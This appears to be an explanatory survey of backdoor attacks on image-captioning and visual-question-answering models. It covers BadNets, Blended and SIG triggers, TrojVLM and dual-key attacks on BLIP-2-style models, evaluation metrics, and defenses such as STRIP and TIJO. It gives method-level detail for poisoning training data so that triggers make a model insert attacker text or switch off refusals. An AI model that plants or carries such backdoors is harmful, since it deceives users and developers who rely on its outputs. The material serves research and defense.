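# Backdoors in Image Captioning and Other Image-to-Text Models

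## From choosing a label to writing a sentence

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary examples has no reason to suspect anything. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. The output of image-to-text models is less constrained. A captioner writes a sentence about a picture, and a model for visual question answering (VQA) answers a written question about one. Researchers studying backdoors in these models have taken their triggers, measurements and most of their vocabulary from the work on classifiers, but not all of these suit image-to-text models.

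### A stop sign with a sticker

The backdoor that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built in *BadNets* has become the standard example. In their scenario, a user pays an outside firm to train a traffic-sign detector and accepts the result if it scores well enough on held-out images, but the firm cheats. To play the firm's part, they took a data set of 8,612 images of US signs, copied some of the stop-sign images, and added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each copied sign. They relabelled the copies as speed limits and trained the detector on the mixture. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. On unmarked signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered images. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified the sign as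 a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The yellow square is the *trigger*, meaning the pattern, object or phrase in the input that activates the backdoor. The *target behaviour* is what the attacker wants the model to output when the trigger is present, here the label "speed limit". The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that carry both the trigger and the attacker's output. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, 90.3% in this case. *Clean performance* is how well the model does its ordinary task without a trigger.

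A high ASR means little without the model's performance on clean images, since a detector that called every sign a speed limit would have an ASR of 100%. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) attacked face recognition using triggers such as a pair of glasses. It also measured how often a *wrong* trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, produced the target identity. That rate should be zero for a precise backdoor.

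Poisoning rates also need care, because papers use different denominators. Gu and colleagues found that an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the whole training set. Chen and colleagues needed only 115 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000, roughly 0.02%, to raise the ASR of one attack above 80%. Other papers give the rate as a share of one class, which produces a much larger number for the same amount of poisoning.

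### Patch, blend and wave

Three image triggers from this early work recur throughout the research on image-to-text models.

The patch is usually called BadNets, after the stop-sign paper. It covers a small area of the image and leaves every other pixel unchanged. When a later paper reports a result for "BadNets" on a captioner, the name refers to the method of adding a patch to the image and changing the output in the training data, not to the 2017 network.

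The Blended trigger, from Chen and colleagues, spreads a second image faintly over the whole picture. For an original image $x$, a pattern $k$ and a blend ratio $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the triggered image is

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

Chen and colleagues blended patterns such as a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise into images. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an image pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 170. A small $\alpha$ hides the pattern from anyone who inspects the training set. The attacker can use a larger $\alpha$ after deployment, and they found that the attack success rate rose with it.

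The third trigger, SIG, is a sinusoidal wave. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added to each pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the value

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f/m),$$

where $m$ is the number of columns. Brightness rises and falls $f$ times from the left edge to the right, by at most $\Delta$ in each direction. On traffic signs they used $\Delta = 20$ and $f = 6$, which gives six faint vertical bands.

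Barni and colleagues were after a stealthier kind of poisoning. They altered only images that already belonged to the target class and left the labels as they were, so an inspector who compares pictures with labels finds no mismatch. The cost is that the network has less reason to rely on the wave, since the ordinary features of the sign already explain the label. In their traffic-sign tests they poisoned 20% of the target class and often had to add a much stronger wave at test time than they had used in training. (With about 1,000 images in each of 16 classes, 20% of one class is a little over 1% of the whole training set.)

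Later studies change the settings. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on image-to-text models, uses a 30×30-pixel patch of random noise at a random position, the Hello Kitty image at a blend ratio of 0.2, and a wave with $\Delta = 40$ and $f = 6$. It also pairs the wave with altered responses, whereas SIG was distinctive in 2019 because it kept truthful labels. A SIG result obtained this way on a captioner therefore measures the effect of the wave pattern, not of poisoning with truthful labels.

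### How a vision-language model writes a caption

Most of the captioners in this research are vision-language models (VLMs), which generate text from an image and, usually, a text prompt. A VLM has three parts. The *vision encoder* turns the image $I$ into a set of vectors. The *connector*, a comparatively small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The *language model* generates the output from the converted vectors and the prompt $x$.

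*BLIP-2* (2023) introduced a VLM that many of the backdoor experiments attack. Its connector, the Q-Former, reduces the encoder's output to 32 vectors of 768 numbers each and is trained to make those vectors hold the visual information most relevant to the text. Another layer maps the vectors into the language model's embedding space. There they serve as prefix tokens, which the language model processes as if they were the opening of the text (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). This training updates only the connector and leaves the encoder and the language model frozen. Other VLMs, such as LLaVA-1.5, use a simpler projection instead of the Q-Former.

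The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a complete text $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Training raises this probability for the correct response to each image and prompt. A poisoned example also consists of an image, a prompt and a response, but the image carries the trigger and the response is the attacker's. An attacker who can only contribute data therefore needs no special training procedure, because the model learns the attacker's text through ordinary training, just as it learns any other caption.

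The product also means that each token depends on the ones before it. An attacker's phrase in the middle of a sentence becomes part of the context for everything that follows, so a backdoor can spoil the rest of the caption even if the attacker didn't intend it. A classifier doesn't have this problem because it gives only one answer.

Captioning and VQA can use the same network and generate text in the same way, with different prompts. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) attacked BLIP-2 on both tasks. For captioning, the prompt is "a photo of", and the model completes it with a description. For VQA, the prompt is "question: {} short answer:", with the user's question in place of the braces, and the model completes it with an answer, often only a word or two. Such a short answer is somewhere between a label and a caption, which may matter when a study reports that an attack works better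 on one task than on the other.

### What an open-ended output allows

The digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked has ten possible outputs. A captioner that writes exactly ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size that the Llama 2 language models use, has $32{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{45}$. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only twenty tokens made sense at each step, there would be $20^{10}$ captions, or about ten trillion.

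The number of possible captions makes a backdoor harder to detect. Someone who suspects the digit classifier can take each of the ten labels and look for a small pattern that pushes every image towards it. The same search is feasible, if slow, for the 1,283 identities in the face-recognition data of Chen and colleagues. It is infeasible for captions, because testing ten trillion candidates at a thousand a second would take more than three centuries. The attacker may also have picked a string that no list of sensible captions contains, such as a web address. A detector for captioning models therefore has to look for some other sign of tampering.

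An attacker can choose the kind of damage a captioner does as well as its content. There are at least four kinds, whereas a backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label. The table illustrates them for a photograph whose correct caption would be "a man washing a red car in a driveway". The triggered captions are invented, but they follow targets from *BackdoorVLM* and from Lyu and colleagues.

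| Target behaviour | Caption when the trigger is present |
|---|---|
| Replace the whole text | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Insert a phrase | "a man washing a red car www.attacksuccessfully.com in a driveway" |
| Substitute one concept | "a man washing a red banana in a driveway" |
| Describe a different image | "a portrait of a woman with folded hands and a faint smile" |

Replacing the whole text most resembles a classification attack, because the fixed sentence works like a single extra label. According to Lyu and colleagues, attacks on the captioners that came before VLMs took this form. Inserting a phrase is harder, because the model must keep describing the picture around it. Selective substitution is harder still, since the model must change one concept and leave the rest of the sentence intact. Even a reader who cannot see the photograph would suspect a caption that puts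 a banana in a driveway, but not one that replaces a car with a van. In the last row, every triggered image yields a description of the same picture (the *Mona Lisa*, in the benchmark), so the text is fluent and contains no odd phrase. *BackdoorVLM* has a category for each of these four attacks and adds jailbreaks, where the trigger switches off a model's refusals of harmful requests.

Free text also requires a rule for what counts as a successful attack, whereas a classifier's output can simply be compared with the target label. Lyu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the exact target phrase appears anywhere in the generated text, so the ASR is the fraction of texts that contain it. *BackdoorVLM* requires a refusal to match a fixed sentence word for word and an inserted phrase to appear at the end of the output.

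Every such rule misclassifies some outputs. If a model refuses in slightly different words, an exact-match test counts the attack as a failure even though the attacker got the intended refusal. A phrase search accepts a caption that repeats the target phrase three times and never mentions the picture, although such a caption no longer passes as normal. Different papers often use tests that aren't comparable, in which case their ASRs aren't comparable either.

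### Scoring captions and answers

Measuring clean performance poses the same difficulty, since a picture has many good captions. Researchers usually compare the model's caption with several that people wrote. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) briefly defines the scores used in this research.

BLEU measures how many of the caption's word sequences also occur in the human captions. The common version, BLEU@4, uses runs of four words. CIDEr also compares word sequences but gives more weight to rare, informative ones, so "trombone" counts for more than "a photo of". CIDEr scores are not percentages, and scores above 100 are common. For questions, researchers use the VQA score, which gives full marks to an answer that at least three human annotators also gave.

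BLEU and CIDEr score captions by their overlap in wording with human captions, which is a poor guide to whether they are true. For example, the human caption "a brown dog runs along the beach" contains four runs of four words. If a model writes "cat" instead of "dog", only one of the four still matches, but if it writes "street" instead of "beach", three do. Each caption has one false word, yet the four-word overlap differs by a factor of three because of that word's position. Averaging over thousands of images smooths out these differences, but it also makes a small, deliberate falsehood easy to miss.

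CIDEr scores also depend on style. In *BackdoorVLM*, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL model scores 37.6 on captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, while its backdoored versions score about 138. The score rose because fine-tuning changed the format and style of the responses, not because poisoning made the model a better captioner. Its VQA score fell slightly, from 83.1 to about 81.7. The useful baseline is a model given the same fine-tuning without the poison. Lyu and colleagues come closer to this by comparing their backdoored models with a BLIP-2 that they had already fine-tuned on clean data for the same task.

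They also need a way to judge captions that contain the attacker's phrase. One of their phrases is seven words long ("i have successfully attacked this model, lol") and would lower any overlap score, so they delete it before scoring. The score therefore measures only whether the rest of the caption still describes the picture, although a user would see the phrase too.

### Method transfer, inheritance and persistence

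The statement that classification backdoors "work" on captioners can mean several things, and studies often run them together.

*Method transfer* means training a new backdoor into a generative model with a method first developed for classifiers. Lyu and colleagues do this when they train BLIP-2 on images with a BadNets patch or a Blended pattern and captions that contain a phrase they chose. They don't use an infected classifier. If the attack works, it shows that a trigger first used on classifiers can be paired with text, but the attacker still has to poison the captioner's own training.

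*Inheritance* means that a generative model acquires a backdoor by reusing a component that already has one. The vision encoder is the obvious route, since VLM developers commonly take a pretrained one and keep it frozen. An attacker can train an encoder so that any triggered image produces vectors close to those of a chosen target picture. Attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with texts and whose encoder many VLMs reuse, work this way. It isn't obvious what a captioner will write from these vectors, because its connector and language model were trained separately from the encoder. If the backdoor does carry over, the developer could check every caption in the training set without finding it, because it came from the encoder.

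*Persistence* means that an implanted backdoor still works after the data, the task or the weights have changed, for instance when someone downloads a backdoored captioner and fine-tunes it on clean medical images. It concerns changes made after the attack, whereas Lyu studies a data mismatch during the attack, when the attacker lacks the original training data and plants the backdoor using data from another source.

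In one experiment in the stop-sign paper, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US sign network, kept its image-processing layers, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. This combines inheritance, because the new classifier reused an infected component, with persistence, because the data and task changed. The new classifier was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate when the trigger was present. In a Swedish classifier built from a clean US network, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%, so most of the damage came from the backdoor.

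The target behaviour had also changed. The Swedish signs fall into five classes, whereas the American ones had three, and the researchers now counted any loss of accuracy as success. For a captioner, the equivalent would be a trigger that makes descriptions worse, which is a much weaker attack than making the model write the attacker's sentence.

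## The first poisoned captioning models

The first poisoned captioning models were simpler than BLIP-2. They typically combined an image network, such as a ResNet, with a small recurrent network that generated the caption word by word, and had no large language model. Although these models are now mostly of historical interest, researchers had already tried two quite different attacks on them: replacing the whole caption and changing a single noun.

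### One sentence for every triggered image

In *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, first presented at a conference in 2022, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can alter the training data but has no control over the model or the training process. They observed that captions mostly describe objects. A caption for a street scene mentions the man and the car, but rarely the bit of sky in the corner where a BadNets patch might go, so they put the trigger on the objects.

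They ran each image through YOLO-v3, a detector that draws a rectangle around any object it recognises from a list of 80 kinds. Inside each rectangle they added random noise to the pixels:

$$I'_{\text{region}} = I_{\text{region}} + 20M.$$

Here $M$ has the same size as the rectangle, and each of its entries comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. About two-thirds of the pixel values therefore change by less than 20 on the scale from 0 to 255. A large object gets more altered pixels than a small one, and no two images have the same pattern. The model presumably learns to recognise the grainy texture.

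The attacker's output was much cruder. Every poisoned image got the caption "you are under attack", and the poisoning rate was 30%. The smaller data set, Flickr8k, has 6,000 training images with five captions each, so roughly 9,000 of the 30,000 training captions were the same irrelevant sentence, which anyone could have found by sorting the captions alphabetically.

The victim model was Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioner with a ResNet101 image network and an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter for the next word. Li and colleagues compared their noise with a BadNets-style white patch. They counted an attack as successful if the caption matched or nearly matched the target sentence. They also measured the false-trigger rate, the share of clean images that the model captioned with the target sentence.

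| Data set | Training data | ASR (%) | False triggers (%) | BLEU-4 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | Clean | – | – | 59.1 |
| Flickr8k | White patch | 90.8 | 2.4 | 56.4 |
| Flickr8k | Noise on objects | 94.6 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Flickr30k | Clean | – | – | 64.4 |
| Flickr30k | White patch | 96.0 | 1.6 | 62.2 |
| Flickr30k | Noise on objects | 97.6 | 2.4 | 63.2 |

The white patch did almost as well as the noise, so the object-based design added little to the success rate. Its main advantage is that the noise is harder to see than a white square. However, the design also set off the backdoor by accident more often. On Flickr8k, about one clean photograph in twenty got the caption "you are under attack", so a buyer who tried the model on a hundred photographs would very probably notice.

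The paper reports that clean performance fell by less than 1%. This is true for BLEU-1, which counts single words, but BLEU-4 fell by 2.4 points on Flickr8k and 1.2 on Flickr30k. The backdoor may not have caused all of this drop, because the poisoned model also had 30% fewer truthful captions to learn from. Training a clean model on the remaining 70% would have separated the two effects.

Kwon and Lee (2022), in *Toward Backdoor Attacks for Image Captioning Model in Deep Neural Networks*, stayed even closer to classification, calling the attacker's output a "target class". They put a trigger in the lower right corner of the image and replaced the caption with a single rare word. On COCO photographs, with a trigger size of 4%, they report an average ASR of 96.67% and an average error rate of 9.65% on the original images.

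These early experiments showed that a patch trigger from the classification literature also works on a captioner, at least when the target is one fixed output and the attacker can poison a large share of the data. Researchers have kept using such triggers. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes them in its COCO captioning tests, which use much larger models.

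### One false noun

A fixed sentence is easy to notice in both the training data and the output. In *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to make the captioner misname one object while describing everything else correctly.

Given a hypothetical photograph of a dog asleep on a green sofa, the attack by Li and colleagues would produce "you are under attack", which is obviously wrong to anyone who sees the picture and suspicious even to someone who doesn't. The attack by Fan and colleagues aims for "a cat asleep on a green sofa". A person looking at the photograph would spot the error but might take it for an ordinary mistake, while a blind user relying on the caption would have no reason to doubt it.

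Fan and colleagues first tried to get this result with existing triggers. They placed each trigger at the centre of a person, changed "person" to "dog" in the caption, and poisoned 5% of Flickr8k. The BadNets patch had an ASR of 0.65%. The noise from Li and colleagues did best, at 8.72%. According to Fan and colleagues, the rates were low because the model can't identify which part of the image the new word belongs to. It might link "dog" to the trigger, or to a cloud that happens to be in several poisoned pictures.

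That is plausible, but the BadNets patch also cut BLEU-4 on clean images from 0.221 to 0.065, a loss of about 70%, which weakens the comparison. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a BadNets patch at six times the poisoning rate lowered the score by less than 5%. Changing one noun in 5% of the examples seems unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the setup of the runs with the 70% loss may explain part of the failure.

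Their own attack differs from the adapted ones in two main ways. The first is that they *learn* the trigger. They take a 16×16-pixel square and adjust it until an object detector reports the wrong object. If $\delta$ is the pattern, they minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \alpha L_{\text{loc}} + \beta L_{\text{cls}}(c_{\text{adv}}) + \gamma L_{\text{obj}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 20.$$

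The first term rewards the detector for still finding the object in the right place, the second for giving it the attacker's label $c_{\text{adv}}$, and the third for still treating it as an object. The constraint stops any pixel from changing by more than 20. The resulting faint square already makes a dog look somewhat like a cat to a neural network. The attacker needs about 100 pictures of dogs and an ordinary detector, but doesn't need to know the captioner's exact structure.

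The second difference is that each poisoned image goes into the training set together with its clean original. The two images are almost identical and their captions differ by one noun, so only the trigger can explain the change. Adding the clean copies made the attack significantly more successful.

With dogs as the source and cats as the target, the ASR was 84.6% and 85.7% for two recurrent captioners on Flickr8k. On COCO, at a poisoning rate of 2.1%, it ranged from 86.3% to 89.5% across three captioners, two of which used transformers. On Flickr30k, Fan and colleagues used people as the source and toothbrushes as the target, and reached 81.2% with one model. For the other model on that data set, the paper reports the same ASR and caption scores as for one of the Flickr8k models, probably because of a copying error. BLEU-4 on clean images fell by 0.005 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even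 multiplied by 100, the BLEU-4 scores are far below those of Li and colleagues for a similar captioner on the same data, so each study's figures are meaningful only relative to its own clean baseline.

The ASR depended heavily on the trigger's position. In one test it was 85.7% with the square at the centre of the dog. The corners of the dog's rectangle often contain only background, and the ASR there was 51.2% at the bottom right and 45.8% at the top left.

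An ASR of 85% means that 85% of the captions contained the word "cat". The test set included only images with one dog and no cats, which rules out truthful uses of the word. ASR doesn't measure whether the rest of the caption is accurate, and the only evidence for that is a set of examples. In one, "A brown dog is playing with a sprinkle" became "A brown cat is jumping up to catch a sprinkle". The second caption still fits the picture apart from the animal, but the backdoor changed more than one word. Showing the triggered pictures to a clean captioner would have been a useful control, since a pattern optimised to make dogs look like cats might fool some models without any poisoning.

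### Defences that expect a louder signal

Fan and colleagues tested their attack against seven defenses, most of which come from work on classifiers. Three look for signs that the trigger dominates the model's output or its internal state.

STRIP blends a suspect image with many others. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger tends to survive the blending, so the model keeps giving the attacker's label, and this stability exposes the attack. Here the trigger controls only one noun, and the rest of the caption varies as it would for any blended picture. The distributions for clean and triggered inputs looked very similar, but the test was small. It used one clean and one triggered image from each data set, each blended with 500 others.

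Spectral Signature and activation clustering are meant to detect a group of training examples whose internal activations differ from the rest, but neither separated the poisoned examples. This fits the attack's design, since a picture of a dog with a faint square on it, captioned as a cat on a sofa, is not much of an outlier among thousands of pet pictures.

A fourth method, Grad-CAM, draws a heat map of the image regions that influence the output. It did highlight the area around the trigger, but the trigger sits in the middle of the dog, a region that should influence the caption even without a trigger.

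ONION, which removes each word of a sentence in turn and measures how much more natural the sentence becomes, had some success. It found nothing on Flickr8k, because changing "dog" to "cat" leaves a natural caption. On Flickr30k it detected many of the false words, because they produced unnatural captions such as "a toothbrush is running". An attacker can avoid this defence by choosing a noun that fits the caption.

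The last two methods change the model. I-BAU retrains it to resist the patterns that most disrupt its output, and CLP removes the channels that react most sharply to small changes in the input. On Flickr8k, I-BAU reduced the ASR from 85.7% to 59.3%, and CLP reduced it to 65.7%. Fan and colleagues call both methods ineffective, which seems fair because most attacks still succeeded.

They ran these defences only on their own attack, so they didn't test whether STRIP would have caught "you are under attack". It seems likely that it would have, since that phrase behaves like a class label. They do point out a weakness in their attack, which is that the training set contains pairs of nearly identical images whose captions disagree about one object. A defender who searched for near-duplicates could remove these pairs, but none of the seven defences does such a search.

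### Two triggers and a list of answers

In VQA, an attacker can put a trigger in the image, in the question or in both. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021), Walmer, Sikka and colleagues built a backdoor that needs both. They placed a small patch at the centre of the image and the word "consider" at the start of the question. The model should answer "wallet" to any question when both triggers are present and answer normally when only one is, which makes users much less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

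These models chose their answers from a fixed list. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Modular Co-Attention Networks for Visual Question Answering*, describe one of the architectures that Walmer and colleagues attacked. Its final layer scores 3,129 frequent answers from the training set and picks among them. Zhou and Mu wrote in 2021 that recent work had mostly treated VQA as classification over a fixed set of answers. The study by Walmer and colleagues is therefore an intermediate case, because the models take an image and free text as input, as a modern VLM does, but output a label. An attacker can make such a model answer "wallet" if that is on the list, but can't make it write a new sentence such as "you are under attack".

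Getting the model to use both triggers was the difficult part. The trigger word reached the VQA model intact, but the patch could reach it only through a pretrained object detector's descriptions of 36 image regions. The detector was clean and frozen, and it had not been trained to detect the patch. If none of the descriptions captured the patch, the VQA model couldn't learn it.

Walmer and colleagues addressed this by changing both the training data and the patch. They poisoned 1% of the examples, in three equal groups. One group had both triggers and the answer "wallet". The other two had a single trigger and the correct answer, to teach the model that one trigger isn't enough. They also optimised a patch until the detector detected purple flowers in it, so that the signal would survive. The table compares this patch with a plain magenta square.

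| Patch | Single-trigger examples in training | ASR, both triggers (%) | ASR, question word alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magenta | Yes | 78.5 | 22.7 |
| Magenta | No | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Optimised | Yes | 98.3 | 1.1 |
| Optimised | No | 100.0 | 98.2 |

Without the single-trigger examples, the ASR is essentially perfect and the model ignores the image. By ASR alone, these two would look like the best backdoors in the table, but neither is really a dual-key backdoor. ASR alone can also mislead in any other study that puts triggers in both the image and the text, including *BackdoorVLM*, which later retested the dual-key idea on models that generate free text.

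Walmer and colleagues then trained 840 clean and backdoored models, a collection called TrojVQA, so that others could test defences. They tried to detect the backdoored models themselves by looking for differences in the weights of the final layer. Their method reached an AUC of about 0.6 at best, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of clean and backdoored models.

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, did much better by using the answer list. For each possible answer, they searched for a word and a pattern in the detector's output that together push the model towards it. In a backdoored model, the search should work unusually well for one answer, the attacker's. This raised the AUC on dual-key models to 0.92, compared with 0.46 when searching for a word alone and 0.67 for a visual pattern alone. Some clean models also had combinations that worked suspiciously well, which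 limits the method even with an answer list. It also requires trying every answer in turn, which isn't feasible for captions.

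## Classification attacks retrained on BLIP-2

In TrojVLM, presented at the ECCV computer-vision conference in 2024, Lyu and colleagues put a backdoor into BLIP-2, which uses a large language model to write captions and answers and needs no list of answers to choose from. They also retrained several older attacks on the same model, which makes the study the most direct early test of whether those methods transfer.

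### How they built and scored the attack

Lyu and colleagues started with a BLIP-2 model fine-tuned on clean data, then trained only its connector, the Q-Former, on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The connector therefore has to learn the whole backdoor, both detecting the trigger in the encoder's vectors and producing output that makes the unmodified language model write the attacker's phrase. They assumed that the attacker controls all the training data and the training process, which is much more control than Li and colleagues assumed.

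The trigger is a 20×20-pixel patch in the upper left corner, covering less than 0.8% of the image. The target text is the word "banana", the sentence "i have successfully attacked this model, lol", or a web address. It is inserted at a random position in every human caption of a poisoned image, and the prompts are left unchanged. The poisoning rate appears to be 10%, because the main results match those reported for 10% in a comparison of several rates.

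If the backdoored model captions a triggered picture "two children i have successfully attacked this model, lol play in a fountain", the image counts towards the ASR because the caption contains the exact target phrase. CIDEr then scores only what remains after the phrase is deleted, "two children play in a fountain". The phrase is not deleted from captions of clean images, so it should lower the score if it appears there by accident.

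TrojVLM did very well by these measures. On Flickr8k, the ASR was between 97.6% and 98.8% for the three targets, and the CIDEr score on triggered images was between 114.3 and 116.5, compared with 113.5 for the clean model on clean images. On COCO, the ASR was at least 98.5%, and CIDEr stayed within about two points of the clean model's 134.7. The backdoor did not measurably harm captions of clean images either. It also worked on MiniGPT-4, which uses a linear projection instead of the Q-Former, and on InstructBLIP, with ASRs from 95.6% to 98.6%.

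### A perfect success rate with no caption left

The comparison with older attacks is more informative. BadNet (the BadNets patch) and Blended come from image classification, and Dynamic adapts a poisoning attack on CLIP. Shadowcast and AnyDoor were designed for VLMs, so their results are weaker evidence about transfer from classifiers. A sixth baseline, BadEncoder, produced neither the phrase nor a usable caption. The table gives results on triggered images, with the sentence as TrojVLM's target.

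| Attack | Flickr8k ASR (%) | Flickr8k CIDEr | Flickr30k ASR (%) | Flickr30k CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model, clean images) | – | 113.5 | – | 95.1 |
| BadNet | 98.0 | 101.5 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 7.6 |
| Dynamic | 98.0 | 111.5 | 92.4 | 84.6 |
| Shadowcast | 100.0 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 7.9 |
| AnyDoor | 99.9 | 90.7 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| TrojVLM | 97.9 | 114.3 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

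On Flickr8k, Blended and Shadowcast have the highest ASR and TrojVLM the lowest, but ranking by CIDEr reverses the order. Blended always produces the phrase, but when the phrase is deleted, almost none of the remaining text describes the picture. BadNet keeps about 89% of the clean model's CIDEr score on Flickr8k and 80% on Flickr30k.

I don't think the evidence supports blaming the Blended trigger, although it covers the whole image and might obscure what the model should describe.

 

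Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data*, retrained most of the same baselines on BLIP-2 while testing a successor attack called VLOOD. On triggered Flickr8k images, Blended and Shadowcast received identical scores on all four caption measures, including a CIDEr of 6.9. Both received the same four scores on MiniGPT-4. Shadowcast changes pixels too faintly for people to notice, so a hidden picture can't explain its scores. Very likely, all four backdoored models wrote the same fixed text for every triggered image.

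A model learns to output only the attacker's text when that text replaces the caption during training. In the 2026 tests in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, the BadNet and Blended targets replace the original answer, and only the TrojVLM and VLOOD targets are inserted into it. The TrojVLM paper doesn't explain how its baselines' captions were written. BadNet could not have scored 101.5 if a fixed text had replaced every caption, so the baselines probably differ in their targets as well as their triggers. If so, Blended's score of 4.5 reflects the choice of target, and the same trigger might do far less damage with an inserted phrase.

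The captioning comparison also covers only triggered images, so it can miss damage to captions of clean images. In the VLOOD experiments on Flickr8k, a BadNet model had an ASR of 99.9% and a CIDEr of 109.6 on triggered images, but its CIDEr on clean images was only 50.0, compared with 113.5 for the clean model. A buyer would notice that drop immediately. The models in these experiments were trained on data that didn't match the test images, which probably explains much of the drop, so the figure can't be applied to the TrojVLM comparison.

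### Answers with the phrase but no trigger

For VQA, Lyu and colleagues also report results on clean images. These are the figures for VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs.

| Attack | VQA score, clean | Phrase on clean images (%) | VQA score, triggered | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | – | – | – |
| BadNet | 65.2 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 94.1 |
| Blended | 65.7 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 75.7 |
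| Dynamic | 66.0 | 96.8 | 65.9 | 97.4 |
| Shadowcast | 65.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 92.6 |
| AnyDoor | 65.3 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 85.9 |
| TrojVLM | 65.5 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 99.6 |

Dynamic has the second-highest ASR and nearly the best answers, but it isn't a working backdoor. The model adds the attacker's phrase to 96.8% of its answers about clean images, so the trigger raises that rate by only 0.6 percentage points. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the phrase appeared in 62.5% of clean answers and 83.9% of triggered ones.

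Dynamic's clean VQA score of 66.0 is also hard to reconcile with the stated scoring. An answer earns marks by matching human answers, so one like "red i have successfully attacked this model, lol" would earn none. If 96.8% of the answers contained the phrase and it stayed in, the score could be at most 3.2. The two figures are consistent only if the phrase was also deleted from the clean answers, which contradicts the paper's description. In that case, a model that is useless in practice would have almost the same clean score in the table as an unmodified one.

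With Blended and Shadowcast, triggered outputs lose less of the clean model's score in visual question answering than in captioning. Triggered answers keep a little under 60% of that score on VQAv2 and about 45% on OK-VQA, while triggered captions kept under 10%. One likely reason is that a model can guess many answers from the question alone but has to rely on the picture to write a caption.

BadNet transfers well on both data sets. On OK-VQA its ASR is 99.6% and its triggered VQA score is 39.8, compared with 45.0 for the clean model. TrojVLM has an ASR of 98.1% and a score of 45.7.

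### Why an inserted phrase damages the sentence around it

The ordinary training loss adds $-\ln p$ for each correct token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. On the poisoned caption about the fountain, minimizing this loss trains the model to write "i" after "children" and "play" after "lol". Both transitions contradict what the language model learned from normal text. The phrase's position is random, so in the next caption it might fall between "in" and "a". When the trigger is present, the model must therefore be able to start the phrase after almost any word and then resume the interrupted sentence. The language model is frozen, so the connector must produce this behavior through the same 32 vectors that carry the contents of the picture.

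Lyu and colleagues found two typical errors in models trained with this loss alone. Some captions contained nonsense such as "eating a spoon", and others repeated the target text. They argue that a small fine-tuning set doesn't give the model enough examples to both learn the phrase and keep its normal associations between words.

Their remedy is a second loss that compares embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the language model. If $\bar e_i$ is the embedding the model predicts at position $i$ of a response with $N$ tokens, and $e_i$ is the embedding of the correct token, they add

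$$L_{\text{SP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\bar e_i, e_i).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the correct word is "children" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The first loss for that token is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, whether the model's top choice was "kids" or "spoon". The second loss is lower for "kids", because its embedding is closer to that of "children". Training applies both losses to clean and poisoned examples, which pushes the model toward the right meaning even where it misses the exact word. However, the second loss still compares one word at a time and doesn't measure whether the finished caption matches the picture.

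The measured gain is small. The table shows triggered Flickr8k images with and without the second loss.

| Target | CIDEr, first loss only | CIDEr, both losses | ASR, first loss only (%) | ASR, both losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 112.9 | 116.5 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| Sentence | 108.4 | 114.3 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Web address | 113.3 | 115.6 | 97.4 | 98.8 |

The sentence target gains the most, 5.9 points, though even there the simpler training had kept about 96% of the clean model's score. On OK-VQA, the same target gained only about 0.1 points. The second loss may help so little there because a one-word answer leaves hardly any sentence to interrupt. The tables give one figure per setting and no spread across training runs, so it's unclear how many of the smaller differences would reappear if the training were repeated.

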